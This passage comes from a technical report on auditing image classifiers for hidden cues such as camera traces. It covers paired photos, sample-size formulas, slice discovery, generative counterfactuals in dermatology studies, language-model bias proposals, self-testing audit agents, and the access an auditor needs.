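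A graded effect that survives these controls shows only that the classifier responds to the software's imitation of the trace, so the result is worth confirming with a few pairs of real photos. A flat result is weaker evidence, because the imitation may be poor, or the classifier may respond to blur only when it occurs with low noise and certain colours.

### Discordant photos, and how many to collect

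An auditor who can't take paired photos or trust edited ones can compare the classifier's accuracy on ordinary and discordant photos. A random tenth of the 2,000 bird photos contains about 10 discordant ones. A classifier that uses only the lens gets all 10 wrong, while one that ignores the lens and is right 90% of the time would get all 10 wrong about once in 10 billion tests (0.1¹⁰). Ten discordant photos are therefore plenty to expose a classifier that uses only the lens.

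Ten discordant photos are not enough to test a classifier that relies on both the object and the lens. Suppose it is right on 90% of ordinary photos and 70% of discordant ones. It will get about three of the ten wrong, where 90% accuracy would lead us to expect one. Three mistakes could easily be bad luck. Four or more would be hard to explain that way, since a classifier with 90% accuracy makes that many only about 1% of the time. But a classifier with 70% accuracy makes that many only 35% of the time, so the test would usually miss the problem.

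The number of photos needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and p is their average. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that a classifier with no real gap would appear to have one in 5% of tests. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the gap if it exists. With accuracies of 90% and 70%,

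n = (1.96 × √0.32 + 0.84 × √0.30)² / 0.04 = 2.46 / 0.04 ≈ 62

Detecting a gap between 90% and 50% accuracy takes only 20 photos per group, while detecting one between 90% and 80% takes 199. In the heron collection, a random test set would need about 1,240 photos, more than half of the collection, to include 62 discordant ones. Taking new photos of herons with a phone is probably easier. If there are so many ordinary photos that the classifier's accuracy on them is practically known, about 30 discordant ones are enough.

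These figures assume that the photos are independent, and bird photos often aren't. A classifier tends to get ten pictures of the same heron on the same morning either all correct or all wrong. The usual correction divides the number of photos by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of photos per bird and r is the correlation between their results. For 60 photos of six herons, ten of each, and an r of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so the photos are equivalent to only about 16 independent ones.

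A gap in accuracy is weaker evidence than a changed answer in a pair, because a heron in a phone photo may be too small to recognise. Pigeons photographed through zoom lenses should be large, sharp and easy to recognise, so a classifier that only has trouble with small birds will usually get them right, while one that relies on the lens will label them as herons. An auditor should therefore report results for the two kinds of discordant photo separately. Matching each discordant photo with an ordinary one by size of bird, light and habitat, as Badgeley and colleagues did with patients and scanners, rules out further explanations.

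### What a probe adds

A probe requires access to the network's internal numbers and gives the weakest evidence that the network uses the information the probe detects. Ramos and colleagues probed encoders for the interpolation method, the formula that software uses to calculate new pixels when it resizes a picture. With four methods, guessing would be right 25% of the time, and probes on the best encoders did well above that. Yet the choice of method mostly had no significant effect on how well the encoders recognised what the pictures showed.

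Counting neighbours takes even less work than training a probe. In the Flickr photos, an average of 70% of a photo's ten nearest neighbours in one CLIP encoder came from the same type of camera (phone or other), compared with 53% in a network trained on class labels. Neighbour counts come a little closer than a probe to showing that a classifier uses camera information, because some systems classify photos by their neighbours. But the whole scene was visible, so part of the difference could come from the content of the photos.

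A failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. Suppose a bird app consists of a frozen encoder with one simple layer on top. If a probe of the same simple kind can't predict the lens from the encoder's output, that layer has very little lens information to use. This holds only if the probe was trained on plenty of photos, with both species and both lenses well represented.

### Looking for groups of errors

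Somebody has to suspect the lens before running any of these tests. When nobody suspects anything in particular, a common approach is slice discovery. A program converts every test picture into an embedding and looks for clusters of similar pictures on which the classifier makes many errors. A person then looks for what the pictures in each cluster have in common.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people draw correct conclusions from such groups. They trained a network to detect everyday objects and used two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, to find groups of errors for airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They made a third set of groups from randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 pictures and described where they thought the network fails, for example on "broccoli on pizza".

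The researchers then checked the descriptions on further pictures, which earlier evaluations had mostly not done. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on matching pictures was at least 20 points lower than on pictures of the object in general. They could find enough matching pictures for 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the groups | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
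| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
| All | 51% |

Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant. So Domino helps, but more than a quarter of the conclusions people drew from its groups were still wrong.

Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures in a Domino or PlaneSpot group were no more likely to be correct than descriptions of such groups overall (60% compared with 61%). Johnson and colleagues suspect that the programs cause this because they search for errors, and so may pick the failures out of a larger set of similar pictures that the network mostly gets right. Three people described each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups.

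For the heron classifier, the method could work if the test set contains enough discordant photos. An encoder that is sensitive to cameras might help by placing the phone herons close together. But the person looking at them would see herons with fairly sharp backgrounds and might write "herons in front of reeds" without noticing the camera's role. If the files still have their metadata, a table of error rates by lens would be quicker and more reliable.

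### Generated images that flip the answer

An auditor can also train an image generator to alter a photo until the classifier's answer changes. The altered photo is called a counterfactual image, and its differences from the original indicate what the answer depends on. This method can reveal unsuspected cues that fill the whole picture, which saliency maps are bad at showing.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers of skin lesions this way, including two from smartphone apps, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. The work later appeared in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). They used one collection of ordinary photos and one of pictures taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for skin. They trained a separate generator for each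 pairing of classifier and collection, ten in all. A generator makes two versions of a picture, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant. The researchers modified the training so that the generator would change only features that push the classifier's answer in the intended direction.

Two dermatologists then compared thousands of these images in random order, without knowing which version the classifier had called malignant. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like a melanoma and described in their own words every difference they noticed. They most often noted darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. But they also noted differences in hair and skin texture, and a pinker background. For one classifier, one version had a pinker background in up to 42% of the pairs.

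A pink tint over the whole picture suggested lighting or the camera's colour balance, and unlike most of the other differences, it was easy to test directly. DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope pictures in steps and recorded each classifier's output. Making the pictures pinker moved DeepDerm's output towards benign, by up to 0.17, and the app Scanoma's output towards malignant. Both results matched what the two dermatologists had seen in the generated images. This is about as strong as the evidence gets in an audit that starts without a suspected cue.

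The generated images could not separate every cause. The malignant versions often had darker background skin, so the classifiers may be responding to skin tone, poor lighting or both. How often a difference appears is also only a rough guide to its importance, because that frequency depends on which changes the generator tends to make and on what the two dermatologists could see. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that people may overlook patterns peculiar to AI.

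Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a similar framework, which trains a generator around a frozen classifier and has been applied to classifiers of eye photographs and chest X-rays. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* reports that experts found the altered eye images from a more recent generator realistic. Realism is not enough for studying camera traces, however, because a generator redraws the pixels and may replace a camera's noise and sharpening with traces of its own that ophthalmologists would not notice.

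For the heron classifier, the method might change the label from "pigeon" to "heron" by blurring the paving stones and leaving the bird alone, which anyone could spot. If the classifier relied on a phone maker's sharpening instead, the original and edited images might look identical.

### Letting a language model propose the bias

A language model can also draw up the list of suspects. Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS*, developed a method for someone who has downloaded a classifier and has neither its training data nor any labelled pictures:

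1. A language model reads a description of the task and, for each class, proposes properties that might matter. For a minibus, it might propose lighting, with the values "daytime" and "nighttime".
2. It writes a caption for each combination, such as a minibus at night.
3. A search engine or a CLIP-based search retrieves 20 pictures per caption.
4. The classifier labels the pictures. The bias score for "nighttime" is its accuracy on those pictures minus its average accuracy on the property's other values.

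An ImageNet classifier recognised minibuses better in daytime pictures than in nighttime ones, which is plausible. To evaluate the method more widely, Guimard and colleagues compared its findings with biases they had measured on labelled collections. They also compared it with the method in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023), which needs labelled pictures because it captions a classifier's mistakes and extracts common keywords. The table gives the share of known biases that each method found. The ImageNet figures are for one of four networks, and the other three gave similar results.

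| Collection and method | Right direction | Wrong direction | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, language model with web search | 12.3% | 6.9% | 80.8% |
| Faces, keywords from mistakes | 4.5% | 3.1% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet, language model with web search | 7.8% | 8.5% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet, keywords from mistakes | 2.4% | 2.2% | 95.4% |

As Guimard and colleagues emphasise, their method finds more than its rival. On ImageNet, however, it got the direction wrong as often as right, for example whether a classifier does better on small objects or on large ones. On faces, it got the direction right about two times in three.

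The sample size probably explains some of this. With 20 pictures per caption, each picture counts for 5 percentage points, which is also the threshold above which the method reports a bias. By the calculation for discordant photos, groups of 20 can reliably detect only a gap as large as 90% against 50%. The pictures themselves are a second source of error. The supplement to *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS* (2025) reports that another AI model judged fewer than half of them to show both the intended object and the intended property. The sample size, at least, is easy to increase by retrieving more pictures.

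The comparison is also a little unfair to both methods, because the labelled collections cover a few dozen properties at most, and the table doesn't score findings outside that list. One such finding, relevant to lenses, is that the focus of the picture was among the strongest biases detected in all four ImageNet networks, in each case for the Norwich terrier. This may be a retrieval error, but it shows that a language model can suggest blur as a possible bias without a hint.

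### Agents that run their own experiments

An audit that tests a fixed list of suspected confounds can't adapt to early results. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave a language model tools to work more like a human auditor. The agent can submit pictures to a classifier and read the scores, look up the highest-scoring pictures, generate new ones, and edit one property at a time, such as the colour of a suit.

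The agent has to test each conclusion it reaches. Suppose it concludes that a teddy bear detector gives higher scores to bears in educational settings. A second copy of the language model writes prompts for teddy bears in those settings and in others, an image generator produces the pictures, and the detector scores them. If the two groups' scores are too similar, the agent revises its conclusion and tests again. In the teddy bear example, it noticed that the highest scores came from pictures of children playing with the bear. The agent usually stopped after two to four rounds.

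Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 detectors with 18 types of planted bias. Each detector combined a program that finds the object with one that checks for a property, and it lowered the score if the property was missing. The agent's conclusions improved with repeated self-testing and were better than those of agents that didn't test themselves. On real models, the agent reported that a CLIP encoder recognises teachers partly by the classroom, and that a detector meant for self-driving cars relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians.

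The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An agent running on a newer, more capable model would probably design better experiments, but its tools would still have the same limits. The planted biases were things another program could recognise, such as colour, material or setting. When the agent asks an image generator for "a heron photographed with a phone", the picture it gets was not taken with a phone. Stojnić and colleagues found signs that generated pictures imitate camera traces, but the imitation may not follow the prompt.

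Work from 2026 has automated more of the process. *SPELUNKA* combines automatic captions with language models to find unexpected associations in models that link pictures and text, without requiring anyone to group the pictures first. *Peel, Don't Whack* adds a filter that tests each written hypothesis with edits. In a collection of celebrity portraits, five hypotheses passed the test, and two of those also passed a further audit. One was about beards, which fits the known link with gender in that collection, and the other was about sports stadiums. In a collection of dog pictures with a planted link between breed and location, the method kept four hypotheses, none of which mentioned the location.

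### Cues without an everyday name

Audit methods that describe cues in words can miss camera traces. Captions rarely mention camera processing, so a language model that relies on them is unlikely to suggest it as a cue. Even if the model suggests it without the captions, matching pictures must still be found by text search, and a search for herons "with strong demosaicing artefacts" is unlikely to return any.

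A keyword may also misname the cue. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* found the keyword "window" for photos to which researchers had added artificial frost, presumably because the captioning program misidentified them as views through a frosted pane. A developer who read "window" might collect more pictures without windows, which would not help. With herons, the likely keywords are "reeds", "wildlife" or "nature", which describe the zoom photos accurately but do not name the cue.

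Different language models also emphasise different properties, according to *LADDER* (2024), which uses them to explain groups of errors. All the models it tested identified the well-known confounds, such as the chest tube that often appears in X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung. But chest tubes have a name and appear in the reports, so this result doesn't show that the models would find confounds without those clues.

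*CUBIC* (Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues, 2025) does not rely on the classifier's mistakes, which matters when a test set has no discordant photos. It uses an encoder that places pictures and words in the same space, and measures whether adding a concept to a general label, such as "bird", moves the label towards one side of the classifier's dividing line. If "bird with a blurred background" lies closer to the heron side than "bird" does, blur is a possible confound. The method can only test concepts that can be expressed in a phrase the encoder represents well.

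In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) search inside the network instead. They break its internal numbers down into concepts and use gradients to find the ones that affect its decisions in a suspicious way. On Waterbirds, this recovered concepts that matched the background, and suppressing the top-ranked ones raised accuracy by up to 17.9 points on the group with the lowest accuracy, without retraining. On celebrity portraits, the concepts only partly matched the labelled confound, gender. A method like this could find a sharpening cue that no one has named, but a person would still have to work out what it was.

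For lenses, a simpler method is to measure a fixed list of properties in every test photo, such as noise, sharpness, JPEG quality, colour balance and whatever the metadata contains, then check which ones correlate with the classifier's errors. This works even for properties that have no everyday name. But testing 20 properties at the 5% level will produce about one false alarm on average. The standard correction is to test each at 0.25%, which means that telling 90% accuracy from 70% takes about 118 photos per group instead of 62.

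### What access an auditor needs

The strongest test, which uses pairs of photos, also needs the least access to the model. An outsider only has to submit the pictures and read the answers.

| What the auditor has | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The classifier's answers | Paired photos, graded edits, discordant photos, biases proposed by a language model |
| Its scores | Small shifts that don't change the answer; agents like the one by Li and colleagues |
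| Its weights | Probes, gradient methods, most generated counterfactuals |
| The developer's test photos with labels and metadata | Error rates by lens, groups of errors |
| A table of class by lens for the training photos | Which photos are discordant |

An audit is more informative if it includes the classifier's confidence scores as well as its labels. A classifier may label a pigeon correctly in both a phone photo and a zoom photo, but with 99% confidence in the first and 60% in the second, and the labels alone would not show this difference.

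Apart from the photos themselves, a table of the lenses used for each class is probably the most useful thing a developer can give an auditor. It contains no personal data and fits on a page, and without it the auditor doesn't know that herons and zoom lenses are the pair to test. The model's weights are far more commercially sensitive and would not directly reveal this pairing.

The auditor also needs to know how photos are processed before they reach the model. If an app shrinks and compresses every upload, the auditor's graded changes in JPEG quality may never reach the network. Ideally, the developer lets the auditor submit files that bypass this processing and describes what is done to users' photos. The developer should also keep the model version fixed during the audit, because results from before and after an update would not be comparable.

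DeGrave and colleagues could not include several other prominent skin classifiers in their audit because the developers declined to share the weights. For ModelDerm, the researchers could obtain only the 2018 version, not the later one approved for use in Europe.
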